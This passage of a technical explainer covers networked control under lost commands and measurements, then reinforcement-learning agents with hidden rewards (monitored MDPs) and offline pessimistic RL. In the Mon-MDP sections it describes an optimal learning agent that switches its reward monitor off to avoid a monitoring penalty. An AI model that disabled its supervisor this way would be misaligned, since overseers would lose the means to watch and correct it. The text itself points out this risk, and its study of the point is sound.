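Zero always performs better than the other option here. A penalty makes the formulas longer, but his equations can still be solved. The table gives some results for *a* = 1.2.

| Penalty *r* | Share of commands lost | Cost with zero | Cost with hold |
|---|---|---|---|
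| 0 | 10% | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| 0 | 50% | 3.57 | 8.16 |
| 0 | 60% | 7.35 | 26.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.81 | 7.42 |
| 10 | 50% | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 60% | 41.5 | 45.6 |

When inputs carry no penalty, the best command is a single sharp correction. If the plant is at 1, a command of −1.2 brings it to 0. If the next command is lost, an actuator that applies zero leaves the plant at 0, while one that holds −1.2 pushes it to −1.2, and to −2.64 after another loss. When inputs are heavily penalized, the controller corrects slowly through a series of small, similar commands, so the last one is a good substitute for the next. Holding loses that advantage when losses are so frequent that the actuator often repeats one command many times. Schenato concludes that neither fallback is better in general, even for a plant this simple.

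The fallback also affects whether an unreliable link calls for stronger or weaker commands. With *r* = 1 and a perfect link, the best command is −0.79 times the deviation. If half the commands are lost and the actuator applies zero in their place, the best multiple becomes −1.02, because each command that arrives has to make up for those that didn't. If the actuator instead holds the last command it received, the best multiple shrinks to about −0.37, because the plant may receive each command several times.

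In these formulas, Schenato measures both the state and the input from the operating point, where the plant needs no correction, so zero input does not necessarily mean "off". For the house in mild weather, the operating point is a boiler running half the time. His zero-input strategy would correspond to a preset of 50%, and switching the boiler off would be a large negative input. His results favouring zero therefore don't support a relay box that turns the heating off. A preset level is a third fallback, and insulin pumps use one.

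An actuator can also fade out its last input when commands are lost. *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo, 2025) studies an actuator that multiplies its last input by a factor *φ* each time it misses a command. A factor of 0 gives the zero-input strategy, a factor of 1 gives hold, and values in between make the input fade. The paper tests this on a model of an upside-down pendulum on a rotating arm, with a controller that sends commands twelve times a second over a radio link subject to Wi-Fi interference.

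| Factor *φ* | Long-run average cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000505 |
| 0.1 | 0.000511 |
| 0.5 | 0.000710 |
| 0.9 | 0.005389 |
| 1 | 0.519529 |

Holding has about a thousand times the average cost of applying zero, but zero doesn't give the fastest recovery. Zacchia Lun and colleagues also calculate the factor by which a disturbance's effect on the average squared deviation is multiplied from one delivered command to the next. The effect dies out if this factor is below 1, and a lower factor means it dies out faster. The factor is 0.984 for zero, 0.993 for hold, and lowest, at 0.980, when *φ* is 0.921. A slowly fading action thus recovers slightly faster than zero from a run of losses, but its average cost is more than ten times as high. Zero looks like the better choice for this pendulum because the difference in recovery is so small, though a designer mainly worried about long interruptions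 might disagree.

A designer can avoid the dilemma with better equipment. Hespanha and Mesquita, in *Networked Control Systems*, describe controllers that send a sequence of future commands in every message, so the actuator can keep following the plan when a message is lost. The designer can also put the controller next to the actuator, so that commands don't have to cross the radio link. Schenato and colleagues found that this worked clearly better in a simulation of a two-link pendulum, and they recommend placing the controller as close to the actuator as possible.

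### How many lost commands a plant can survive

Suppose that inputs are free and the actuator applies zero when a command is missing. A command that arrives cancels the deviation and leaves only the new noise. A command that doesn't arrive leaves the deviation to grow by the factor *a*. If *M* is the average squared deviation, then

next *M* = *λa*²*M* + *Q*

If *λa*² is below 1, *M* settles at *Q* / (1 − *λa*²). Otherwise it grows without limit. The critical loss probability is therefore 1/*a*², which is 0.69 for *a* = 1.2 and 0.25 for *a* = 2. For a stable plant, 1/*a*² is greater than 1, so the average stays bounded even if the link loses every command.

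Schenato shows that holding the last input has the same threshold in this plant. This is because a disturbance that strikes just after the last delivered command grows by the factor *a* at every step, and an input chosen before the disturbance cannot respond to it. For the same reason, a preset level, a fading input or a buffer of future commands may improve performance below the threshold but cannot change the threshold in this plant.

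The same limit applies to lost measurements. If a reading gives the state exactly, the average variance of the prediction error stays bounded only when the chance of losing a reading is below 1/*a*². Plants with several unstable directions and one actuator tolerate fewer lost commands, because the threshold becomes 1 divided by the product of the squared growth factors. In Schenato and colleagues' two-link pendulum, each step lasts only five milliseconds, so deviations in two directions grow by just 6.1% and 3.3% per step, and the controller could lose about 83% of its commands.

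A controller past the threshold can still perform well most of the time. With *a* = 2 and a loss rate of 30%, slightly above the critical 25%, seven commands in ten arrive, and each removes the whole deviation. Ten losses in a row have a probability of about six in a million, but they multiply the squared deviation by about a million. Longer runs of losses are rarer but contribute more to the average squared deviation than shorter ones. A test of a few thousand steps could easily miss the problem.

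### When nobody confirms delivery

So far the controller has found out, one step late, whether each command arrived. Some links send no such confirmation. The controller then has to predict the state without knowing which input the plant received, and the equation for the prediction error gains a term:

*P*(*k* + 1) = *a*²*P*(*k*) + *Q* + *λ*(1 − *λ*)*u*²

The added term grows with the square of the action, as the penalty for an uncertain gain did in the cautious rule. The gain at each step is effectively 1 if the command arrives and 0 if it is lost, and without confirmation the controller cannot determine which, so a larger command makes the plant's state harder to predict. In this plant, then, losing the confirmation of an action can be a reason to make the action smaller, but losing a measurement of the state is not.

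Without confirmations, the best policy is also much harder to find. Schenato and colleagues work through an example with two decisions left and noisy, unreliable measurements, and show that the best action is no longer a fixed multiple of the estimate. If readings are exact when they arrive, a simple multiple is optimal again, but the plant still tolerates fewer losses than it would with confirmations. With *a* = 1.2 and equal loss rates in both directions, their condition for a bounded cost can be met with losses of up to about 53% without confirmations, compared with 69% with them.

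Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola (2019) prove in *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* that going without confirmations always raises the control cost when several actuators each have their own unreliable link, even if every measurement is perfect. But Schenato and colleagues found links with and without confirmations comparable at moderate loss rates, and thought the simpler link, without confirmations, attractive for that reason. Automatic resending doesn't solve the problem for either kind of link, because by the time an old command arrives, the controller has usually computed a better one.

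### A gain that changes at every step

Random loss of commands is one case of a more general limit described in *The uncertainty threshold principle* (Athans, Ku and Gershwin, 1977). Suppose the controller measures the state perfectly, but the gain *b* changes randomly at every step, independently of its earlier values. The controller knows the gain's mean *m* and variance *p*. Unlike in the last section, where the gain stayed the same, an experiment can't improve the controller's estimate of the next gain, because it reveals only the gain for a step that is already over.

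The threshold follows from the cautious rule. Left alone, a deviation *x* becomes *ax* at the next step, so the rule's action is a multiple *h* = −*am* / (*m*² + *p*) of the current deviation. With that action, and leaving the noise aside, the average squared deviation changes at each step by the factor

*a*²*p* / (*m*² + *p*)

If it is 1 or more, the average squared deviation grows from step to step even under the best action, and no policy has a finite cost over an unlimited future. *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977) proves this for the more general case in which *a* is also redrawn at random.

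A command that may get lost has a gain of 1 with probability 1 − *λ* and a gain of 0 otherwise. The gain has mean 1 − *λ* and variance *λ*(1 − *λ*), so *m*² + *p* is 1 − *λ*. The growth factor is then *a*²*λ*, and keeping it below 1 gives the same critical loss probability as before. The best multiple *h* is −*a*, the full correction. A certainty-equivalent controller would treat the gain as always 1 − *λ* and send an oversized command to compensate. Caution reduces that command to the one that would be best over a perfect link.

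Beyond the threshold, the cautious action still does better than inaction, which leaves the growth factor at *a*², but no action of any size can stabilize the plant. The designer has to improve the link, slow the plant or find a way to stop it.

Unreliable sensors impose a similar limit. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) considers a sensor that multiplies the state by a random factor with mean 1 and variance *σ*², and gives a strategy that works whenever 1 + 1/*σ*² exceeds *a*². The same inequality applies to a random control gain with mean 1. *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (2018) reproduces the original threshold numerically with *a* random, *b* random, or both, and in each case the cost becomes infinite once the variance is too large. Research on systems with random coefficients continues, with applications from investment portfolios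 to biology, according to *Stabilizing Rate of Stochastic Linear Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (2025).

A designer can miss the threshold by discounting future penalties, as economists often do. A penalty one step later might then count for 0.9 of the same penalty now. Ku and colleagues show that, with this discount, an optimal policy exists for any growth factor below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the factor is 1.05, an optimal rule still exists, but under that rule the average squared deviation grows by at least 5% a step forever. They therefore advise checking stability separately whenever a model uses discounting.

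Average cost can also mislead because a few very bad runs can dominate it. *Parameter-Sensitivity Study for a Linear-Quadratic Control Problem with Random State Coefficients* (Tesfatsion, 1978) simulates a plant with a known gain and an *a* redrawn at every step around a mean of 2. The threshold for such a plant is a standard deviation of 1. Over ten periods and fifty runs, the average total cost was about 44 at a standard deviation of 1.0 and about 8,200 at 1.5. Above the threshold, the costs were extremely skewed, with a few runs much worse than the rest. Tesfatsion concludes that expected squared error can hide large swings that have a small but significant probability, and supports looking at the whole distribution of costs. A controller beyond the threshold could still be acceptable for a short job if its owner can tolerate a rare bad run.

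### Where zero action is safe

If the signal may never return, zero action is safe only if the plant, left alone, settles in a state its owner can tolerate. The house settles with its boiler off, but on the cold night it settles at −12 °C. In an unstable plant, zero action may still be the best response to a brief loss, as it was for the pendulum, but it relies on the next command arriving soon.

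This lesson depends less on the details of the model than the numbers do. The calculations assume, for instance, that the controller has the right value of *a*. If it uses 1.2 when the true value is 1.25, its correction for a deviation of 10 leaves 0.5 behind. Its model predicts zero, so it does nothing more, and after ten more steps without measurements the deviation has grown to about 4.7, even without noise. In a stable plant, the remaining deviation would have faded away. The claim that lost measurements are no reason to act less is therefore safest over short gaps and in stable plants, and an uncertain gain is again a reason for caution.

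The assumption that losses are independent is more doubtful, because interference and broken equipment tend to cause losses in clusters. For links that switch at random between working and failing, Hespanha and Mesquita give a condition that depends on the chance of recovery, whatever the overall loss rate. The chance that a dead link works again at the next step must be greater than 1 − 1/*a*², or about 31% for *a* = 1.2. A link that loses 60% of its messages independently meets this condition, because it has a 40% chance of recovery at every step, but a link that loses only 1% of them in bursts averaging five steps does not, because its chance of recovery is 20%.

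Zacchia Lun and colleagues compared three controllers on a simulated pendulum whose link delivers about 91% of commands on average, but only 2.6% in its worst condition. A controller designed for independent losses at the same average rate was unstable by their measure, yet it performed best in 99.95% of a million runs. The remaining runs contained a burst of sixteen lost commands, lasting more than a second. When those runs were included, the controller designed for bursts performed slightly better.

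The models also leave out any safe way to stop. Their plants run for ever, and the controller can only vary how hard it pushes. Many real machines have a brake, a valve that springs shut or a parking position, which turns an unstable plant into one that stays where it is. Using it differs from setting the input to zero, because it can be the largest action available, and it has to work without feedback. Where such a state exists, the critical loss probability no longer limits the designer. A controller with *a* = 1.2 that carries on through five missed readings and then brakes limits the variance of its prediction error to about 12, however unreliable the link. But it may stop often. If 30% of readings go missing independently, five in a row occur about once every 590 steps, so a controller acting twelve times a second would stop more than once a minute.

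## A learning agent whose rewards are hidden

Every controller discussed so far had a formula for how bad a state would be, so it could still evaluate a predicted state after losing a measurement or a command. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has only its rewards to judge outcomes by. If they stop arriving, it gets no new evidence about whether its actions help or harm, even with perfect sensors and working controls.

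Suppose a learning agent runs the boiler in the invented house, and the owner scores the comfort of the rooms until going to bed at eleven. After that, nobody enters a score, but the agent still has to choose settings. In 2024, researchers at the University of Alberta proposed a formal model of such tasks, the monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP).

### The environment and the monitor

A Mon-MDP consists of two linked processes. The environment is the task itself, and it produces a reward after every action, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward. It has its own states, such as "supervisor present" and "supervisor absent", and it may have its own actions, such as asking for a score. Each step then involves three quantities:

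- The environment reward, which always counts towards the agent's total.
- The displayed reward, which is either the environment reward or a blank.
- The monitor reward, which the agent always sees. It is usually negative and represents the cost of being monitored.

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of environment and monitor rewards, with later rewards discounted slightly. When the supervisor described in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* leaves, the monitor's state changes but the task stays the same.

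Active reinforcement learning, the forerunner of this model, lets the agent see any reward by accepting a fixed penalty. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) treats this as a special case. With other monitors, the agent may have to walk to a button before any rewards appear, or find out which of several experts is available, and a request may fail even after the agent has taken the penalty for it.

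### Carrying on unobserved

In a Mon-MDP, the environment reward depends on the state of the environment and the agent's action, not on the state of the monitor. Anything the agent learned about an action's reward while the supervisor was present therefore still holds after the supervisor leaves. The agent can store this knowledge in a reward model, which in a small task is a table of the average reward seen for each action in each state, and use the model's predictions in place of the rewards it can't see. Once the model is accurate, the agent has no reason to act differently when it stops seeing rewards.

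If monitoring carries a penalty, the best policy may be to turn the monitor off. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 a step and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. A ten-step walk with the monitor on then incurs a total penalty of 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet plant loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. The robot can ask to see its reward at any step, for a further 0.2. There are more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table, so neural networks estimate the rewards and the values of actions. The experiment compares three ways of handling a blank:

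- An agent with a reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.
- An agent that recorded each blank as zero never stopped asking.
- An agent that discarded every step with a blank learned to ask whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned about watering only from steps with a visible reward.

Both of the simpler methods led to worse policies. More dangerously, recording blanks as zeros also removes the penalty for drowning a plant from the agent's data whenever the agent doesn't ask. Discarding blanks makes an agent depend on supervision it no longer needs, even though this method looks more careful.

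The advice to carry on rests on two assumptions that may fail outside a simulation. One is that the reward for a given action in a given state never changes. If the owner starts to prefer cooler bedrooms, a reward model that was accurate in the autumn will be wrong by spring, and an agent that has switched off its monitor will get no evidence of the change. A drifting gain caused the same problem for the cautious controller. The other assumption is that the monitor only supplies information. Real supervisors do more than that, so an agent that did without one to save 0.2 a step could lose much more than information about its rewards.

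### Why an optimistic agent never pays to look

An agent can keep acting without seeing its rewards only if it has seen them at some point, and the usual methods of exploration may never lead it to see them. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end, next to where the agent starts, and a large coin at the right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. Once it knows the coins' values, its best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button.

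Many exploration methods rely on optimism, meaning that the agent starts with a high estimate for everything it has not tried and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is disappointing, the estimate falls and the agent tries something else. In the corridor, however, the agent collects the small coin, sees a blank, and has no reason to lower its estimate. Both coins still have the same high estimate, the small one is closer, and pressing the button would only add a penalty, so the agent collects the small coin in every episode. Unlike a controller in the turn-off phenomenon, which does too little to learn, this agent keeps acting and still learns nothing. Pressing the button would be a form of probing and, as with an unknown gain, is worthwhile only if the agent has enough time left to use what it learns.

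Parisi and colleagues replace optimism with an exploration schedule. Their method, Directed Exploration-Exploitation (Directed-E²), counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, including the states and actions of the monitor. At step *t*, it finds the state-action pair with the lowest count, *N*, and computes log *t* / *N*. If this ratio is above a threshold, the agent goes to that state and tries that action; otherwise it takes the best action it knows. Because the logarithm grows slowly, exploration becomes rarer over time but never ends. The method eventually finds the best policy if every reward is visible under some condition that the agent can reach.

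### Rewards that never appear

That condition is often unrealistic. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* points out that sensors may cover only part of a building, and human supervisors may never be available in the evening. If even one reward always stays hidden, the agent may be unable to learn the best policy however long it explores, and the paper calls such a problem unsolvable.

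Defining a sensible goal for such cases starts with the set of problems that the agent cannot distinguish from the real one. These problems have the same states, actions, monitor, and rules for how actions change the state. They differ only in the rewards that the monitor never shows, so no sequence of actions could produce evidence for one over another. If each reward is visible at least some of the time, the set contains only the real problem. Otherwise it can contain infinitely many, since each hidden reward could have any value in the permitted range.

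The minimax-optimal policy is the one with the best worst-case total over this set. Lowering a reward never raises any policy's total, so every policy does worst in the same problem in the set, the one where each hidden reward has its lowest permitted value. The minimax-optimal policy is therefore the best policy for that one problem.

The paper gives an example with three actions. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. Under the worst-case rule, the agent assumes that left leads to a snake and goes up to the gold.

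The agent acts less here only in the sense that it avoids one action. The rule doesn't favour inaction in general, because staying still is also an action whose reward may be hidden. If the agent never sees the reward for standing in a certain room, it assumes the worst about standing there and goes somewhere with visible rewards. If it never sees any reward, it assumes the same reward for every action. It then has no reason to prefer careful work to careless work, and if the assumed reward is negative and the task can end early, the rule favours ending it as soon as possible.

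### Looking first, then assuming the worst

An agent doesn't usually know in advance which rewards it will never see. A reward that has been hidden twenty times may be permanently hidden, or it may appear on the next try. Monitored MBIE-EB, the algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, has to find out which while it learns the task.

It builds on an older method, model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), which keeps a model of the task and adds a bonus to anything the agent has rarely tried. If the agent has tried an action *N* times in some state, the planner uses

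average reward seen + *β* / √*N*

where *β* sets the size of the bonus. After a hundred tries the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. The agent follows the best plan under these inflated rewards, so it either collects a good reward or gets data that shrink the bonus. Monitored MBIE-EB changes this method in three steps.

The first step is to give the agent separate bonuses for its uncertainty about the environment reward, the monitor reward and where each action leads. The count for the environment reward rises only when the monitor displays that reward, but the count for where an action leads rises every time the agent takes the action, since it always sees the next state. On its own, this step can make the agent return to the same action forever, because if a reward never appears, its count never rises and its bonus never shrinks.

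The second step removes this problem by having the planner use the lowest permitted reward, instead of the average and its bonus, until the agent has seen an environment reward at least once. The agent then avoids permanently hidden rewards, but it also avoids rewards it merely hasn't seen yet.

The third step therefore sets some episodes aside for observing. In these, the planner ignores the task's own rewards. It gives the agent credit for trying actions whose reward has never appeared, equal to the highest chance of seeing that reward that is still plausible. After *n* blanks in a row, this is

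1 − *e*^(−*c*/*n*)

where *c* sets how cautious the estimate is. With *c* = 3, the formula gives the chance of visibility at which *n* blanks in a row would happen about one time in twenty. It is 95% after one blank, 26% after ten and 5% after sixty. A smaller, ordinary bonus also encourages the agent to learn where actions lead.

The agent needs observing episodes less often as time goes on. In the experiments, the total allowed grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes so far. At the published setting, the limit is almost all of the first 1,460 episodes, about 1,850 of the first 10,000 and about 2,300 of the first 100,000.

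The paper tests whether the last two steps are both necessary by removing each in turn. Without the worst-case values, the agent learned well when every reward could appear, but when some could not, it kept going back to those. Without the observing episodes, the agent did well if the monitor always displayed the rewards it could, because one visit was enough to show whether a reward could appear. It failed when the monitor displayed those rewards only 5% of the time, because 95% of first visits then showed no reward, and the agent assumed the worst about good actions and stopped trying them. An agent would need 90 visits to have a 99% chance of seeing such a reward at least once.

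### How long it takes to see enough

The paper also proves a bound on how long the algorithm can perform badly. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps on which the policy's worst-case value is more than *ε* below the best possible is at most proportional to

*SAH* / (*ε*³(1 − *γ*)⁵*ρ*)

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the maximum episode length and *γ* the discount factor. The smallest nonzero chance that the agent sees a reward when it tries to is *ρ*, so seeing that reward once takes 1/*ρ* tries on average. If *ρ* is 5%, one reading takes an average of 20 tries, and ten readings take about 200.

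The 1/*ρ* term determines the bound only when it is larger than the number of states. Otherwise, rewards appear readily enough that the agent takes longer to learn where its actions lead than what they are worth. No algorithm can remove the term, because the paper derives a matching lower bound for a simpler problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options.

Rewards that never appear don't count towards *ρ*, because the agent can eventually give up on them. A reward that appears once in a million tries therefore weakens the guarantee far more than one that is permanently hidden. However, the bound is of little use for estimating actual running times. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the term (1 − *γ*)⁵ alone multiplies the bound by ten billion, and the paper acknowledges that the theory doesn't suggest workable settings.

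### The Bottleneck experiment

The main test of pessimism is a small grid called Bottleneck. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and each episode lasts at most 50 steps. A button on the grid turns the monitor on or off, and the monitor's starting state is random.

| Event | Reward | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at the treasure chest, which ends the episode | 1 | Only with the monitor on |
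| Staying at the gold bars, which ends the episode | 0.1 | Only with the monitor on |
| Reaching the snake | −10 | Only with the monitor on |
| Reaching a cell with a permanently hidden reward | −10 | Never |
| Any other move | 0 | Only with the monitor on |
| Each step with the monitor on | −0.2 | Always |

The minimax-optimal policy takes the shortest route to the chest that avoids the snake and the hidden cells. If the monitor starts on, the agent turns it off on the way.

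The experiment compared Monitored MBIE-EB with Directed-E² in two versions. In one, an active monitor displayed every reward outside the hidden cells, and in the other it displayed each with a probability of 5%. After every 100 steps of training, the agent played 100 test episodes without exploring. On average over 30 runs from different random starting points, Monitored MBIE-EB reached the minimax-optimal policy in both versions, though it took much longer at 5%. Directed-E² didn't reach it in either version and kept visiting the hidden cells.

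Part of this difference comes from the starting values. Directed-E² began with random estimates of the rewards, as its designers recommend, and had no way to correct the estimates for the hidden cells. According to the paper, Directed-E² also converges on the minimax-optimal policy in the long run if its estimates start at the lowest reward instead. It still learned more slowly in further tests with that change, especially with complicated monitors. The comparison is therefore good evidence for assuming the worst about hidden rewards, but weaker evidence for the paper's own algorithm.

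When the agent received an accurate model of the 5% monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the minimax-optimal policy. It no longer had to learn by trial which rewards could appear, or how often. A designer who knows that a camera doesn't cover the back room, or that a supervisor never works evenings, can save the agent some trial and error by including this in its model.

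The paper also compares both algorithms on 48 earlier benchmarks, which combine several small grids with different monitors. With one monitor, only one of four experts is available at each step, and the agent has to ask the right one. Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. Every reward in these benchmarks is sometimes visible, so the 43 wins show that it explores efficiently but don't test the worst-case rule.

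The test scores also leave out the harm done in training. In an observing episode, the agent ignores the task's rewards, so it will enter a hidden cell many times, losing 10 on each visit, before it stops trying to observe the reward there. These losses don't matter in a simulation, but a robot or a medical device would need some other protection while it explored.

### The price of assuming the worst

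The worst-case rule rules out an action whose reward is hidden, even if the action is excellent. In the snake and treasure example, suppose the rewards match those in Bottleneck: −10 for a snake, 0.1 for the gold and 1 for the chest. An agent that maximised its average reward would go left if the chance of finding the chest were above about 92%. The worst-case rule would still rule out going left at 99%, because it ignores probabilities. Bottleneck cannot reveal this weakness, because its hidden cells all contain the lowest possible reward. If they contained treasure, the same policy would miss all of it.

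*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* discusses the case in which the left path does lead to treasure, and defends the agent's refusal to go left because the agent can't know the treasure is there. The agent has also tried the action many times before ruling it out, so the refusal doesn't come from a lack of exploration. This answers the objection that a better learning algorithm would have found the treasure, but it doesn't show that the agent should assume the worst. A designer may have evidence that the agent lacks, perhaps from similar buildings or from the way someone laid out the grid, and a policy that used it could do much better on average. Assuming the worst is easiest to justify when one bad outcome would be intolerable and nobody has a credible estimate of its probability.

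The rule also depends on the lowest permitted reward, which the designer has to set. In a hypothetical version of Bottleneck where the only route to the chest crosses one hidden cell, the rule values that route at 1 plus the lowest permitted reward, ignoring discounting, and the gold at 0.1. The agent will therefore cross if the designer sets the lowest reward above −0.9 and take the gold if the designer sets it below. If the setting is −0.5 but the cell's true reward is −10, the agent will cross in every episode, for a net loss of 9 each time, and never see the loss. If the setting is −10 but no cell's reward is below −0.5, the agent will give up the chest unnecessarily. It cannot correct either mistake from experience because it never sees the hidden cell's reward.

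The third weakness is that the paper assumes displayed rewards are truthful. This rules out cases such as a monitor that always displays zero, but broken instruments do sometimes report zero instead of nothing. A single displayed number ends the worst-case assumption about an action, because the planner then uses the average of the rewards seen. If Bottleneck's monitor displayed a false zero in a hidden cell, the agent would treat a loss of 10 as harmless and could include that cell in its regular route. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* leaves noisy and deliberately false rewards to future research.

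### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

Monitored MBIE-EB treats every state separately, so it can't use the reward for watering a plant in one corner to learn about a plant in another. A neural network can generalise from one plant to the other. In a second version of the plant-watering task, the robot sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the strict definition, because the rewards in the right half could be anything. The worst-case rule would assign a reward of −1 to every action there, including standing still, so the robot would stay on the left and let half the plants dry out.

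The robot with a neural reward model watered the plants properly on both sides. The 2026 *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version of the study measures how well the model generalised by dividing its average squared error on hidden rewards by its average squared error on visible ones. The ratio was 1.004, so the model was practically as accurate on the right as on the left.

In the next test, only the right half contained cacti, and watering one carried a penalty of 1. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although they look different in its input, and the error ratio rose above two billion. Mistaking a reward of −1 for +1 gives a squared error of only 4, so for the ratio to be that large, the model's errors in the visible half must have been almost zero. An engineer who checked the model only against visible rewards would have missed the mistake.

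To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about strange ones. *k*-of-*N* optimisation draws *N* of these models at random and trains the policy to maximise the average prediction of the *k* models that predict the lowest reward for it. Using only the lowest of ten predictions is more cautious than averaging the lowest five. In this test the robot could learn about ordinary plants and cacti in the visible half, but the other half also contained several kinds of plant that it had never seen. The table shows the average number of waterings per episode with a single reward model, and the change under each of the two cautious policies.

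| Plant | Single model | Worst five of ten | Worst one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rewards visible | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, rewards hidden | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| Novel, first kind | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| Novel, second kind | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| Novel, third kind | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

No policy watered the two remaining kinds. The single model watered the first novel kind so often probably because that plant's code in the robot's input is the exact opposite of the cactus's code, which made it look like an exceptionally good plant. How often it did so varied widely across the 30 runs (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 8.02).

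The cautious policies did less only where the robot had little relevant experience. They watered ordinary plants more often than the single model did, even where the rewards were hidden. Some of that improvement may come from having many models, since a group of models is often more accurate than one. The method also works only if the models disagree. If all 500 had learned only from ordinary plants, they might have made the same mistake about cacti, and choosing the most pessimistic one would have given little protection.

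## An agent trained only on past records

The plant-watering robot could at least move around the room and try things. In offline reinforcement learning, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learns only from data already collected, typically hospital records or recordings of human drivers. The rule that produced the data, perhaps a doctor's habits or an older program, is called the behaviour policy.

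A log contains only the results of the behaviour policy's choices, so an agent trained on it never sees what its own choices would have done. An offline agent can't try an action even once, whereas an agent with hidden rewards can try it many times before assuming the worst about it.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

Suppose the owner of the house gives an agent a winter's log of boiler settings and comfort scores. The owner used the usual setting on 100 similar evenings and tried nine other settings for one evening each. The true average score is 0.5 for the usual setting and 0 for each of the others, but every recorded score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 scores reduces the typical error for the usual setting to 0.1, while the error for each of the others is still 1 because each has only one score.

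The highest of nine such one-off scores is about 1.5 on average, purely by luck. An agent that picks the setting with the highest average score will pick one of these nine about 96% of the time. It will expect about 1.5 and get 0. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but using the same data to estimate the values and to choose the largest introduces a bias.

An optimistic agent learning live would soon correct this mistake by trying the overrated setting. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with a fixed log, optimism only leads the agent to confidently choose actions it has little data on.

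In tasks with many steps, the error also spreads. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. It moves each estimate towards the recorded reward plus the discounted highest *Q* in the next state. That highest *Q* may be an overestimate for an action nobody took there, and the error then passes back to every state that leads to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which standard algorithms, trained on a fixed log, did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced it, and the gap widened as the log grew.

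The usual remedy is pessimism. The agent subtracts a penalty that is large where data are scarce, instead of adding the exploration bonus. In the heating example, let the penalty be *c*/√*N* for a setting with *N* recorded evenings.

| *c* | Penalty on the usual setting | Penalty on each of the others | Chance of choosing the usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 47% |
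| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 99% |

But the penalty can also make the agent miss a good setting. If one of the nine settings were really worth 2, an agent with *c* = 3 would choose it only about 12% of the time.

### What pessimism guarantees

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved how much such an agent can lose. The argument is short for a single decision. Let Γ(*a*) be the penalty on action *a*, and suppose it is at least as large as the error in that action's estimate. The penalised estimate is then never above the true value, and never more than 2Γ(*a*) below it. Since the agent picks the action with the highest penalised estimate,

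true value of the chosen action ≥ its penalised estimate ≥ penalised estimate of the best action ≥ true value of the best action − 2Γ(best action)

This bound does not depend on the penalties on the other actions. Over many steps, the loss is likewise at most twice the total penalty along the path that the best policy would follow. The log can have poor coverage everywhere else, and the learned policy need not resemble the behaviour policy. For tasks with a certain linear structure, Jin and colleagues show that if the log covers that path well, quadrupling the number of recorded runs halves the bound. No other method can do much better in the worst case.

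The guarantee is weak if the log barely covers the best path. For example, if the owner tried the best heating setting only once, and the penalty on it is 3, the bound allows a loss of 6. The proof also assumes that the log comes from the task the agent will face, so the guarantee would no longer apply if the owner installed a new boiler.

The theorem also doesn't prove that pessimism beats the alternatives. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved that for one-step problems like the heating example, rules that add a bonus, subtract a penalty or do neither are all minimax optimal. They needed a different criterion to justify pessimism, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best achievable value in each problem. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on which problems a designer expects.

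### MOReL and its HALT state

In 2020, two methods turned pessimism into practical algorithms for simulated robots. One of them, introduced by Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) in *MOReL*, learns a model of the plant and works in four steps:

1. Train four neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order.
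2. For any state and action, measure the largest distance between two networks' predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, mark the pair as unknown.
3. Build a pessimistic copy of the task. Known pairs lead where the model predicts and earn their ordinary reward. Unknown pairs lead to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and where every step has a reward of −*κ*.
4. Search for the best policy in this copy.

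With *κ* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, entering HALT leads to a total of −100, so the search avoids plans that pass through unknown pairs. HALT exists only in the imagined task. If the finished policy reaches an unknown state in the real world, it keeps choosing actions instead of stopping.

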